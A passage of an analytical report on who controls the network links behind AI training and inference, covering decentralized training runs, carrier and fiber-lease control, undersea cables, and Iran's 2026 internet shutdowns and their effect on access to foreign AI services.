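Lidin and colleagues' own model has 72 billion parameters, and they describe the run as the largest of its kind as of March 2026. Anyone with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs could join. An average of about 17 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part in total. In each round, every participant trained for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 values in its outer gradient, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This made the update about 146 times smaller than the full gradient at 32 bits. Each participant stored what it had not sent and added most of it to the next update, which may be why 2-bit values worked here but not in Google's tests.

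The paper reports that communication took 70 seconds per round, leaving the GPUs computing 94.5% of the time, on links limited to 500 Mbit/s down and 110 Mbit/s up. These figures are inconsistent. A compressed update for this model is about 2 gigabytes, which would take over two minutes to upload at 110 Mbit/s. Downloading the updates of 19 other participants at 500 Mbit/s would take another ten minutes. At those speeds, the GPUs would have been computing only a little over 60% of the time. The times would roughly match if the limits were in megabytes per second. The run would then have needed about 4 Gbit/s down and 0.9 Gbit/s up, which many offices and data centers have but few homes do.

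The table compares the internet runs with a model that Meta trained in a conventional data center. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25%. Lidin and colleagues tested all four models the same way.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Where | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Internet | 32.7% |
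| Consilience (first run) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Internet | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Internet | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | One cluster | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B is the only one of the three internet models that comes close to a conventionally trained model of its size. It scored lower than Llama 2 on several other tests, including 80.6% against 84.3% on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a passage. Llama 2 is also an old model to compare against, from 2023, and the two models differ in training data as well as method. The comparison shows that slow links did not ruin the model, but it can't separate the effect of the links from the effect of the data.

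The participants shared their updates by uploading them to storage run by Cloudflare, from which the others downloaded them. They therefore didn't have to connect every pair of machines, but the most widely dispersed run in the table passed through one company's service. Cloudflare, or a government with power over it, could have interrupted the run without locating any of the participants. The group could presumably have moved to another storage provider, with some delay.

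#### How far it can scale

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used between 6×10²² and 6×10²³ operations, about a thousandth of what the largest models took. Covenant-72B, finished later, falls in the same range at roughly 5×10²³, assuming six operations per parameter per token. The number of operations used by internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold a year for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

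Epoch doubts that today's decentralized training networks will reach the frontier this decade. It expects the main limit to be the number of chips people are willing to contribute, rather than bandwidth. INTELLECT-1 used only two simple ways of saving bandwidth, and adding stronger compression could allow a model eight times larger, trained with about 64 times as much computing. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have supported a training run of about 2×10²⁵ operations in 100 days. A network with as much invested in equipment as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could manage about 3×10²⁷. From such comparisons, Epoch concludes that these networks could grow between 30 and 3,000 times.

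Training across more sites also lowers the quality achieved with a given amount of computing. Epoch interprets the published results as showing that going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the computing. If the same trend held up to 10,000 sites, reaching the same result would take six times as much computing. No experiment has used nearly that many sites, so this estimate is a rough guide at best. It matters more for volunteers than for a company with five large campuses.

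### Reinforcement learning between sites

Reinforcement learning suits slow links better, because almost all the traffic runs one way, from the training site to the machines that generate answers. Those machines can also work with a slightly outdated model. According to Epoch, it often lags two to five updates behind the one in training, and new parameters can be sent while the old ones are still in use.

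*INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports the first large experiment of this kind, in which contributors around the world trained a 32-billion-parameter model. Epoch counts more than 800 machines that generated answers, which together had four times as much computing power as the machines that did the training. Prime Intellect trained the model's successor, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional centralized setting, so the approach has not clearly replaced a good data center even for its own developers.

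If a carrier cut off one group of answer-generating machines, the training site would have fewer answers to learn from but could continue. If it cut off the training site, the other machines could keep producing answers, but their model would no longer improve and the answers would soon be too old to use. In the two-data-center arrangement described in the previous section, all the answers come from the far side of one link, so cutting that link would stop learning almost as completely as it would in synchronized training.

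### What a carrier could still do

Throttling gives a carrier little control over a run built this way. The carrier would have to push the link below a few tens of gigabits per second to affect the example run, and the operator could respond by compressing more or synchronizing less often.

A cut still reduces the computing available for training, by an amount that depends on the number of sites. If a cable between two equal sites fails, the site with the synchronizer can continue with half the computing. With eight equal sites, losing one removes an eighth. The isolated site can keep training alone, but the experiments did not measure how much of its work could be kept after days or weeks apart. The recovery procedure discards that work, because the returning site copies another site's parameters.

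Rejoining takes more bandwidth than normal operation. A returning site in the example run would have to receive about 48 terabits, which takes eight minutes at 100 Gbit/s. The schedule allows four minutes, so the other sites would have to pause for about four more. If a carrier restored only 8 Gbit/s, the pause would last more than an hour and a half. Repeated cuts, each long enough to force a recovery, would therefore do more damage than their total length suggests. None of the experiments includes an opponent who times interruptions to force recoveries. The failures in Google's experiments are random, and Covenant-72B's safeguards are designed for dishonest participants rather than a hostile network.

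The models are also small by current standards. The largest in Google's quality comparisons has 9 billion parameters and Covenant-72B has 72 billion, while the model in the example has a trillion. The trends in the papers favor larger models, but no published result here confirms those trends at a trillion parameters.

These experiments also don't show how the largest developers train. Epoch expects those developers to avoid training over the public internet because they can afford more efficient data centers, though the same methods would work on a company's private links between its own campuses. Google and Meta have published a good deal of research on these methods. Epoch thinks this is partly because the methods help with reusing older hardware and surviving breakdowns. A carrier that cut a link between two AI campuses would probably not know in advance whether it would stop the training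 run or just remove one site's share of the work.

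## Who owns the fiber

AI companies often call the links between their data centers "dedicated" or "private". Either word can describe a cable the company built itself, fiber strands it holds in a carrier's cable, or capacity a carrier runs for it. A carrier's power over a link depends on which arrangement applies.

### Microsoft's network between AI sites

Microsoft calls the network that joins its Wisconsin and Atlanta data centers the AI WAN (wide area network). The network also connects older supercomputers and will eventually reach sites under construction elsewhere in the United States. According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the connected sites support OpenAI, Microsoft's own AI Superintelligence Team and its Copilot assistants. OpenAI's work at these sites therefore depends on links that Microsoft controls. If a carrier interrupted one, OpenAI would have to wait for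 Microsoft to resolve the problem with the carrier.

Microsoft writes in its technical post that it delivered "over 120,000 new fiber miles" across the United States in a year. In another account, it describes the 120,000 miles as dedicated fiber for the AI network, and says it built some of the network's cables and repurposed others it had acquired years ago. It also says its overall mileage grew by more than 25% in one year. Fiber it already held wouldn't raise that total, so at least some of the 120,000 miles must be recent additions, but Microsoft doesn't give a breakdown in either account. "Acquired" could mean bought or leased for the long term.

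How large a network appears also depends on the unit. A fiber mile is one mile of a single strand, while a route mile is one mile of a cable's path, however many strands the cable contains. A construction program that Zayo, a US carrier, announced in April 2026 covers 8,000 route miles and more than 15 million fiber miles, an average of about 1,900 strands along the route. At that density, Microsoft's 120,000 fiber miles would fit in a 64-mile route.

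Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* puts the Wisconsin and Atlanta sites roughly 700 miles apart. If Microsoft had laid all 120,000 fiber miles between them, the route would have about 86 fiber pairs. The real number is presumably lower, because the network serves other sites too. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design used about 120 pairs. Fiber miles help in estimating capacity, but not in judging how easily someone could cut the network off, because one excavator can sever every strand in a trench.

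The large cloud companies also work with carriers. Keith (2026), in *AT&T Said It Added Record 769,000 Internet Connections in Third Quarter*, reports that AT&T's chief executive, John Stankey, named Amazon Web Services and Microsoft among the companies working with AT&T on high-capacity connections. IEEE ComSoc's *Lumen deploys 400G on a routed optical network* reports that Microsoft chose Lumen, another large US carrier, to expand its cloud network's capacity, and that Google and Microsoft worked with Lumen on ExaSwitch, an on-demand optical network. These deals don't show which links carry training traffic. As described earlier, Meta's engineers usually need new fiber for each pair of AI sites, and a long route almost always crosses other people's land.

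### What the carriers are building

In August 2026, Zayo announced that it was working with Nvidia on more than 8,000 miles of long-haul fiber. About 3,000 of those miles are new routes, including Denver to Chicago and Atlanta to Ashburn, Virginia. The rest are overbuilds, which add fiber along routes that Zayo already operates. An overbuild adds capacity, but if the new cable follows the old trench, a customer with strands in both cables could lose both to one cut or one dispute with a landowner.

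Nvidia doesn't own any part of the network. *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic* (Casper, 2026) quotes a Zayo spokesperson describing Nvidia as a customer rather than an equity partner. Zayo will build, own and operate the routes. Nvidia will have significant access to capacity on them, and Zayo will sell the remaining capacity to others.

Zayo analyzed purchases by nearly 6,000 customers in 2025, according to Data Center Frontier's *Zayo, NVIDIA Build the Long-Haul Backbone for Distributed AI*. Demand for long-haul dark fiber doubled in a year, and data-center customers bought 2.6 times as much wavelength capacity. Hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and other carriers made 95% of the long-haul purchases.

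The growth figures call for some caution, since Zayo profits if customers fear a shortage and could have increased its sales by taking business from rivals. Its projection that AI-related bandwidth demand will grow two to six times by 2030 calls for the same caution. The breakdown of buyers seems more reliable because Zayo has less to gain from misstating it. The breakdown shows that carriers buy from one another, so a link sold by one company may run through another's cable.

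Lumen's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), lists over 340,000 route miles of fiber. The company sells private networks to large customers as Private Connectivity Fabric, and the report describes these sales as its main way of making money from its network assets. Fierce Network's *Lumen says neoclouds now fuel its enterprise growth* reports that most of the buyers had been hyperscalers, but that neoclouds, newer companies that rent out GPUs, were starting to join them.

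Lumen (2026) put the total value of signed agreements at over $13.5 billion in its third-quarter results. New deals have slowed, though. Lightwave's *Lumen further cements its AI networking presence* quotes chief executive Kate Johnson as saying that Lumen signed roughly $2.5 billion in deals in the last quarter of 2025. In the first three quarters of 2026 it signed $700 million. Large contracts arrive unevenly, so this may mean little about demand, but it doesn't fit easily with claims that dealmaking is steadily accelerating.

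Most of this money is for private links, but the public internet backbone matters more for inference. *Lumen CEO* (Narcisi, 2026) reports Johnson saying that AI traffic on Lumen's public backbone had grown more than 1,000% since April but was still a small percentage of the total. The small share is plausible because text conversations need little data.

A customer in a dispute with one carrier would want another nearby. Stankey claims that more than 90% of mapped US data centers are within 10 miles of AT&T's fiber, and more than 80% within one mile. But nearby fiber may not have enough free strands, or may not reach the right city by a different route. A training link that needs dozens of fiber pairs may have to wait for new fiber to be built.

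### What a dark-fiber lease gives the customer

A company that wants fiber for many years without laying a cable can buy an indefeasible right of use (IRU), which lets it use particular strands in someone else's cable, often for about 20 years. "Indefeasible" means that the owner can't simply take the right back. The contracts and standard terms below come mostly from ordinary telecom deals, some of them decades old. A cloud company spending billions could probably negotiate better terms, but it would have to negotiate over the same issues.

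One redacted contract on Law Insider, a library of legal documents, concerns a nationwide network that the seller was about to build. The buyer wanted to own, or have an indefeasible right to "use and control", 24 of the roughly 96 fibers in the seller's planned cable. It wanted the same rights to one spare conduit, an empty pipe through which it could later pull its own cable. The sites for amplifying and regenerating the signal were part of the seller's system.

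Sellers also tend to keep control of the route. In a contract between the carriers Qwest and GTE, which FindLaw reproduces, Qwest had the final say over any section it hadn't finished designing or had no permission to build, as long as the route still passed through the agreed cities. FiberLight's *Attachment D Dark Fiber Lease and Colocation Product Rider* (2023) leaves the route to the carrier's "absolute discretion" and allows FiberLight to obtain any part of it from other fiber owners. A customer that leases from two carriers as a precaution could therefore end up with both leases in the same cable for part of the route. To rule this out, the customer would need the right to see and approve the routes.

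#### Land, huts and repairs

A fiber lease depends on rights of way, the permissions that let the carrier run its cable across land belonging to railroads, highway agencies and private owners. A Time Warner Cable lease in the records of Cabarrus County makes the service subordinate to the permits and rights of way the carrier needs to keep the fiber in place. It also bars the customer from subleasing or transferring the fiber.

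Verizon's *Dark Fiber* (2022) is somewhat more favorable to customers because Verizon promises to maintain the rights it needs throughout the term. But Verizon isn't in breach while it is trying to renew an existing right, unless the landowner has given notice of default or refused to renew. Under either set of terms, a landowner who has no contract with the AI company could put the company's link at risk.

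A government can provide the land for a fiber cable and also hold the right to use some of its fibers. Under the Idaho Transportation Department's *Master Shared Resource and Indefeasible Right of Use* (2022), a company that wants to use highway land gives the department an exclusive IRU for some of the company's dark fibers. The department keeps that right even after the master agreement ends.

On long routes, the carrier usually owns the amplifier sites too. Zayo's 622-mile dark-fiber route from Umatilla, Oregon, through Prineville to Reno, Nevada, has 13 of them, according to Data Center Frontier. They are about 44 miles (71 kilometers) apart, within the range Nokia gives. Customers commonly install their own amplifiers in these huts, so the carrier can't adjust the signal. But the carrier controls access to the huts and their power supply, and losing power at one hut takes down the whole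 link.

The carrier normally handles repairs. In another contract on Law Insider, the seller grants the right of use and also provides maintenance and repair. This makes sense when several customers share a cable, because none of them would want a rival's crew splicing it. But it means the customer can't speed up a repair by sending its own technicians.

Under WIN Technology's *Dark Fiber Services*, the customer gains no ownership of the fiber, but WIN agrees not to use the cable's other strands in a way that materially interferes with the customer's strands.

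If the customer breaks the contract, the default clause determines what happens. A typical clause would let the carrier end the customer's right to the fiber if the customer still hasn't paid after a warning and a grace period, even if the contract calls that right "indefeasible". A carrier that ended a lease without grounds could owe heavy damages, which is a real deterrent when the customer has the legal budget of Microsoft or Google. A court might also order the link restored, but the training sites would be disconnected until it did.

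#### Lit service in South Korea

With lit service, the carrier keeps everything described above and also runs the transmission equipment. KT, one of South Korea's main carriers, introduced such a service for AI data centers in October 2026. Telecompaper's *KT launches dedicated AI network service with speeds up to 800 Gbps* reports that it offers dedicated circuits at 400 and 800 Gbit/s, up from KT's previous maximum of 100 Gbit/s. The Russian trade site ServerNews' *«Выделенка» для ИИ* adds that KT plans the shortest route for each customer over its 840,000 kilometers of fiber and provides backup channels. KT hasn't disclosed how it switches traffic to the backup or what delays customers should expect.

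The backup channels are useful against accidents, but not against KT itself or a government order to KT.

How much this matters depends on the training method. If the two sites in the earlier example trained in step, they would fill two of KT's fastest lines. With the schedule from Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, they would need only one of the older 100 Gbit/s circuits. An operator that trains this way can choose from more carriers because it doesn't need the fastest lines.

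### Undersea cables

Most of the large multi-site training described so far took place within one country. Undersea cables matter more for inference, when users and the model are on different continents. In CircleID's *Submarine Cable Resilience Faces Growing Threats From Aging Fleets and Concentrated Ownership*, Geoff Huston, chief scientist at the internet address registry APNIC, counts 607 cable systems in service, totaling about 1.5 million kilometers. He points out that satellites couldn't take over their traffic.

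*Content providers submarine cable holdings list* (Mauldin, 2024) traces the cloud companies' move into cable ownership to Google's investment in the Unity consortium, whose cable entered service in 2010. Mauldin's list of cables in which Google, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon had invested grew from 20 in 2017 to over 60 in 2024. At first these companies mostly joined telecom consortia. *Hyperscalers seizing the reins of the submarine cable industry* (Total Telecom) reports that they now often do without telecom partners, especially in the Atlantic.

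Their share of cable use is much larger than their share of the cables. Internet Society's *Hyperscalers Are Carving up the Ocean Floor Into Private Internet Highways* (2024) reports that the four companies' share of the international undersea capacity in use rose from 10% to 71% in a decade. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscalers Dominance of Subsea Cable Capacity to Increase in the AI Era* gives a more recent figure of about 75%. Yet the 60 or so cables on Mauldin's list are about a tenth of the systems Huston counts. The difference arises partly because the newest cables carry far more than old ones, and partly because the companies also use cables they don't own. TeleGeography's *A (Refreshed) List of Content Providers' Submarine Cable Holdings* notes that they have bought fiber pairs in other cables and hold leases and IRUs on many more.

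A telecom company can't throttle Google's traffic on an undersea cable that Google alone owns and operates. But an AI company without its own cables has to rely on a carrier or on a cloud company that may also be a competitor.

Every undersea cable has to come ashore at a landing station, where it connects to fiber on land. The station's operator controls the building and often the connections out of it, and the state may require a license for the landing. KT operates separate stations in Busan and Geoje that can back each other up. The Korea Times' *KT, KISTI launch Korea's 1st 400 Gbps super-fast data highway to US* (2026) describes a new research circuit between Daejeon and Chicago that uses one of KT's five cable systems, which reaches the United States without passing through a third country. KT plans to diversify its landing stations, but a South Korean customer that uses KT both between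 data centers and across the Pacific would still depend on one company for both connections.

Cable owners also depend on outside suppliers. Four companies make most long-distance undersea systems: SubCom in the United States, Alcatel Submarine Networks in France, NEC in Japan and HMN Tech in China. Owners commonly share specialized repair ships, and Huston's article lists the age of the repair fleets as a threat. A manufacturer or repair company can delay a new cable or prolong an outage, but it normally could not switch off a working cable.

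### Who can interrupt each link

The table gives the usual arrangement for each type of link. The third column omits physical damage by outsiders, which is possible on all of them.

| Link | Usual owner | Who can interrupt it | Usual alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiber within a campus (mostly training) | Data-center operator | The operator | Other fiber on the same campus |
| A company's own cable between sites (mostly training) | Cloud company | The owner; landowners and agencies that grant rights of way | A second route; a training method that sends less data |
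| Dark fiber between sites (mostly training) | Carrier, with a long-term right for the customer | The carrier, at its huts and connection points; landowners and agencies | Strands from another carrier in a different trench |
| Lit wavelength or circuit (training or inference) | Carrier | The carrier, remotely | Another carrier's circuit; dark fiber where available |
| Private undersea cable (mostly inference) | One cloud company | The owner; the landing-station operator; states where it lands | The owner's other cables; leased capacity elsewhere |
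| Consortium undersea cable (mostly inference) | Several telecom and cloud companies | The cable's operators; landing-station operators; states where it lands | Other cables, preferably from a different landing station |
| Public internet backbone (inference) | Carriers | The carrier that handles the traffic | Another transit provider; direct peering |
| User's access line (inference) | Mobile or broadband company | The access provider | A second connection from another provider |

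## National gateways and internet shutdowns

When a model runs abroad, the user's questions and the model's answers have to cross the user's national border, whichever undersea cable or cloud network carries them the rest of the way. How easily a government can stop them depends partly on how many companies hold the international links, because officials have to instruct each one. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) describes two gateways in Iran: the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC), a state-owned carrier that handles most traffic in and out of the country, and a research institute that mainly serves universities. Instructing TIC alone is therefore nearly enough to cut the country off. Iran also has a domestic network, the National Information Network, which connects banks, government systems and local apps and can keep running while the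 gateways are closed.

### How a gateway blocks traffic

A government can cut its country off from the internet by withdrawing the BGP routes to the country's addresses, as Iran did in part during protests in November 2019. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that the share of Iran's prefixes (blocks of addresses) visible to the rest of the internet fell from 85% to 55% in about four days. Withdrawal cuts off everyone who uses the addresses, including officials and businesses the government wants to keep online, and it is visible to anyone abroad who monitors BGP.

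A state can instead leave the routes in place and have the gateway's routers discard the packets. This lets it exempt approved users, who need a working route to receive replies. Filterwatch, a digital-rights project that monitors Iran's internet, argues that withdrawing all routes in January 2026 would have deprived the state of the "plumbing" it later used to let selected traffic through.

Blocking by address is imprecise because many services share addresses on the same content-delivery network, so filters also look at names. Before an app contacts a service, it looks up the service's address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. Iran's filters intercept these lookups and answer requests for censored names with the address of a block page on the domestic network. They also inspect packets for the names of censored sites. Most web connections are encrypted, which hides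 what someone asks a chatbot, but the opening message usually contains the site's name in readable form. If that name is on the blocklist, the filter injects a message that ends the connection.

A state can also make a service too unreliable to use. Iran began throttling connections widely during the protests of 2009, according to New Lines Magazine's *Iran's Internet Blackout Was Decades in the Making*. In early January 2026, filtering appeared to target QUIC, a newer protocol that many messaging and video apps use. Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* shows that QUIC's share of web requests on one of the country's largest networks fell from as much as 40% to under 5% by 3 January. Phones showed a connection but apps wouldn't load. Aceto and colleagues found that traffic from people fell much further than traffic from automated software, probably because people give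 up on a bad connection while programs keep retrying. Throttling alone does little to a text conversation with a model, so dropping packets or interrupting connections would disrupt one more effectively.

All of these methods start from an open network and block parts of it. With an approved list, often called a whitelist, the gateway instead discards everything except traffic to approved destinations or from approved users, so officials no longer have to find and block each new service.

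### What outsiders can measure

Iran's government publishes little about how it runs its network, so researchers rely mostly on measurements from abroad. BGP collectors in many countries record which addresses each network announces. These records show within minutes when a network withdraws its addresses, but they don't show when a gateway discards packets.

Active probing catches those. IODA, an outage-monitoring project at Georgia Tech, sends probes to 4.2 million blocks of 256 addresses at least once every ten minutes and counts the replies. A missing reply doesn't prove an outage, because the address may be unused or behind a firewall. Replies can also be false. After each of Iran's two shutdowns in 2026, Censys, a company that scans the whole internet daily, counted about 3.6 times as many Iranian devices as before. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka tested every address in 20 of the affected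 blocks and, from four of their five locations, got replies from about 93% of them. Equipment at the gateway was fabricating the replies, which were all the same 46 bytes and sometimes came from addresses that no device can use. Scan data alone would have made the shutdowns look like increases in connectivity.

As a check, IODA also monitors a range of unused addresses, called a network telescope, which receives some of the packets that infected and badly configured devices constantly send to random addresses. Packets from Iran show that devices there can send data out, but not which sites a person could open. This traffic recovered on 24 January, three days before Iranian networks began answering probes again.

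Cloudflare and Kentik, a network-monitoring company, measure traffic volume, which reflects ordinary use more closely than the other measures do. Each company sees only part of the traffic, and volume also falls when people stay offline for reasons other than a shutdown.

None of these methods covers the domestic network, and all of them can miss local cuts. In the days before the January shutdown, authorities disrupted connections around Tehran's Grand Bazaar and its universities without an obvious drop in national figures. Volunteers inside the country can test individual services with an app from OONI, a censorship-monitoring project. Their tests showed WhatsApp mostly working before January's shutdown and blocked after it. Cui argues in *When Networks Stay Up, But Services Disappear* for measuring services from outside the country as well, because in June 2025 many Iranian networks stayed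 visible in routing data while their services became unreachable.

### Iran's shutdowns in 2025 and 2026

That June shutdown came during Iran's 12-day war with Israel. TIC left its routes in place and filtered traffic at the gateway, using DNS tampering, packet inspection and a list of permitted protocols. Filterwatch reports that the shutdown lasted about 60 hours, while Aceto and colleagues report roughly two weeks. The longer figure probably includes the filtering before and after the most severe restrictions.

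#### January 2026

The next shutdown followed nationwide protests. TIC began withdrawing routes for IPv6, the newer of the internet's two addressing systems, at 11:42 UTC on 8 January. Filterwatch interprets this as an attempt to push users onto the older system, IPv4, which the state's inspection equipment handles better. IPv4 traffic began to fall at 16:30 UTC (20:00 in Tehran) and had almost stopped by 18:45 UTC. TIC also disconnected from several foreign carriers, including Russia's Rostelecom, but about 98% of the IPv4 address space stayed visible in BGP.

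For roughly the first ten days, the authorities shut down much of the domestic network too, along with text messages and many phone lines.

Published lengths for this shutdown range from about seven to 20 days, mostly because the sources disagree about when it ended. Aceto and colleagues count to 18 January, when Google Search started working again for some users, and get about ten days. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka count to 25 January and get 17. Filterwatch's *A Month of Iran's Internet* (2026) gives 18. Cloudflare (2026) saw traffic recover more fully on 27 January, 19 days after the start, and the monitoring group NetBlocks gives 20. New Lines Magazine's figure of about seven days is too short to fit any of the measurements. Most people therefore lost general access to the global internet for 17 to 20 days, and the access that returned was heavily filtered.

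#### February to May 2026

The second shutdown began at about 07:00 UTC on 28 February, within hours of the first American and Israeli airstrikes, and lasted 87 days, until 26 May. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka give 86 days because their daily scans showed only signs of partial enforcement on 28 February and the full collapse on 1 March.

NetBlocks called Iran's blackout the longest nationwide outage ever recorded (SBS, 2026). But *Iran's Internet Blackout*, a Kentik analysis by Madory, points to a blackout in Libya in 2011 that lasted nearly six months. Iran has about 15 times as many people as Libya had then, so its blackout may still be the largest government-ordered outage by population.

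The table compares different measurements from before, during and after the second shutdown. The first three rows come from Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, the fourth from Cloudflare and the last from NetBlocks.

| Measure | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian prefixes visible in BGP | 87.6% (5 January) | 85.9% (24 May) | 86.1% (28 May) |
| Test addresses reachable by probes | No data | About 2% | About 10.5% |
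| Devices counted in Censys scans | About 935,000 (January) | 10,000–11,000 at the sustained low | 3.34 million (June), mostly false |
| Traffic, compared with the 2026 maximum | 100% at its peak | Well under 1% | 40% at the peak on 26 May |
| Connectivity, compared with before the shutdown | 100% | About 1% | About 86% |

The routing data barely changed while almost every other measure fell sharply. The researchers probed one fixed address in each prefix, and many of those addresses may never have had a device that would answer, so the low response rate after the return doesn't mean that only a tenth of Iran reconnected. The change in responses is more informative than the rate, because nearly the same set of about 430 prefixes responded again to all five test locations, from New York to Singapore, within a single 18-hour window. That suggests one central decision, as does the earlier loss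 of state, commercial and mobile networks together. The paper attributes the shutdown to null routes, which tell routers to discard packets, but its probes can't distinguish these from a firewall.

The 86% connectivity and 40% traffic figures measure different things. According to Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026), NetBlocks measures whether devices can connect, while Kentik, which also put traffic at around 40%, measures how much data moves. Many networks were back, but YouTube and Instagram were still heavily restricted, as they had been before the shutdown, and some free VPNs (virtual private networks, which are encrypted tunnels to a server elsewhere) had disappeared. Web requests were also concentrated in Tehran, which accounted for 91.6% of them at the time of the return, according to Cloudflare. The traffic figure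 is the better guide to whether people could use the internet as before.

A month later, users interviewed for *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) said that speeds had declined further and that Instagram and TikTok were hard to reach even with a VPN. By September, the authorities had restored access to its level before the latest restrictions, according to the Azerbaijani outlet Vesti.az (2026). It also quotes Iran's first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, as saying that filtering weakens the state's security because so many people use VPNs to get around it.

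### Approved services and approved users

Late in the January shutdown, the government began reopening selected foreign services to the public. According to Filterwatch, these included Google, Bing, Gmail, app stores, Google Maps, GitHub (where programmers store and share code) and ChatGPT. Instagram, Telegram and YouTube stayed blocked, and the government also blocked WhatsApp and LinkedIn, which had worked before. Filterwatch thinks economic losses forced the partial reopening. The communications minister put the cost of the shutdown at about 5 trillion tomans a day and said online businesses could survive for only about 20 days. Officials may also have been more willing to allow ChatGPT than WhatsApp because a chatbot doesn't help protesters talk to each other, but none has given that reason.

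A separate system grants access to approved people. Senior officials have "white" SIM cards that reach the global internet, and under pressure the government extended them to some professions. At the Tehran Chamber of Commerce, merchants had to show identification, register their devices' addresses and sign a pledge not to misuse the connection, which worked only in certain parts of the building. On 14 April the government formally introduced "Internet Pro", which IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) describes as unfiltered access for state bodies and authorized businesses. IODA saw possible traces of it in a small rise in Google Maps use and in background traffic from Irancell, a mobile operator in the scheme.

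ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026) followed 97 verified accounts on X based in Iran. Of these, 64 kept posting between 8 and 18 January, and the group published about 40,000 posts from 28 February to 23 April. The researchers drew their sample from a website that tracks accounts with access during shutdowns, so it confirms that privileged access existed but can't be used to estimate how many people had it. In February, The National (2026) reported that the government called claims of an approved list "entirely baseless", but in March a government spokeswoman confirmed that selected users were getting access.

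Others bought unofficial connections to the open internet. *The price of access* reports that these cost 4 million to 7 million rials per gigabyte during the war, 40 to 70 times the earlier price of getting around the filters. Text was still cheap at those prices for anyone who could find a seller, because a gigabyte carries more than 2 million tokens of streamed answers even with the heaviest overhead in the earlier calculations.

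### What happened to AI services

There is much less evidence about AI services than about the network. No study compares the number of Iranian requests to foreign models before and during the shutdowns. The approved list shows that ChatGPT was nominally available in late January. Aceto and colleagues' paper reproduces the list from Filterwatch, so it does not independently confirm this. For the second shutdown, IODA lists Google Search and Google Images as restored to the public, but limited to domestic content, and does not mention ChatGPT.

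Iranian developers are increasingly unable to reach coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot reliably, according to a newspaper report from May relayed by Iran International. The newspaper doesn't say how many developers lost access, and its claim that such tools speed up software production by up to 50% is unverified. *Iran's Internet Shutdown Is Crushing Businesses* (Jakarta Globe, 2026) quotes a software developer who said the shutdown wiped out remote work and that his former employer had laid off almost everyone. Tehran Bureau reports that businesses couldn't open Slack or Teams or retrieve files from the cloud.

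Losing access to a foreign model would have been one of many problems for these firms. Estimates of the total cost, including one of $30 million to $40 million a day by a member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce, don't separate the cost of losing AI from that of losing messaging, advertising or payments. A product built on a foreign model would presumably have stopped working at once, but none of the reports describes such a case.

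### When the AI company does the blocking

In October 2026, Iranians who opened the ChatGPT app saw a message that their country wasn't supported. Gooya News (2026), relaying Iran's Fars news agency, attributes this to OpenAI's restriction on Iranian addresses. It reports that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok have all excluded Iran since their launches. Until October, Iran's communications ministry had kept ChatGPT reachable by routing around the restriction within the country's network infrastructure, while the state blocked much of the foreign internet.

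This explains how ChatGPT could appear on Iran's approved list without OpenAI's approval. It also means that neither the state nor OpenAI can guarantee access alone, since OpenAI can refuse requests from Iranian addresses even if the state opens its gateway.

The legal risk of breaking American sanctions gives companies a reason to refuse service to Iranians. Opinio Juris' *The Right to Science Under Siege* (2026) argues that companies go further than the sanctions require by withholding Gemini and development tools from Iranian researchers who were already suffering from the state's shutdown. An Iranian deputy communications minister claims, according to the Fars news agency, that about 30% of major sites and services are closed to Iranians from the American side. He has an interest in blaming Washington, and Fars doesn't say how he arrived at the figure.

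China has long filtered foreign sites at its border while its companies built their own platforms, and Russia has developed domestic services and blocks many Western platforms and VPNs (Prakash, 2026, *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation*). China's filters also block ChatGPT, though OpenAI itself did not offer the service in China or Russia when it launched in 2022. In July 2024, OpenAI moved to cut off API access from unsupported countries. Anthropic went further in September 2025 by barring companies majority-owned from unsupported countries such as China, wherever they operate. Such a rule works through contracts and identity checks, so opening or closing a national gateway does not affect it.

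If Beijing stopped filtering ChatGPT, people in China would still need OpenAI to allow them to use it. Users in Russia must appear to be in another country for OpenAI to serve them, so the state's action against VPNs makes ChatGPT harder to use even where the state has not targeted it.

### Who gains from a closed gateway

Closing a national gateway cuts off foreign models but does not directly affect models running inside the country. During Iran's second shutdown the domestic network stayed up, so a model on an Iranian server could in principle have kept answering Iranian users, with no foreign competitors. If the state also controlled that server, or could give orders to its owner, it would have influence over the only models most people could reach.

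Iran's experience supports this for domestic services in general. Banks, government systems and local apps ran on the national network while the global internet was unavailable. None of the reports covers whether Iranian-hosted AI models kept working. The protection isn't automatic, because in January the authorities also closed much of the domestic network, which would have made a local model as unreachable as a foreign one.

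Domestic hosting doesn't remove every foreign dependence. Fars reports that restrictions on the certificates websites use to prove their identity recently disrupted Iranian banks. A chatbot hosted in Tehran that relies on foreign certificates or software updates could have similar problems. It also needs chips and a model whose developer has released its parameters or agreed to a local copy. The operator has to copy the model before the gateway closes, but that is easier than meeting the other requirements.

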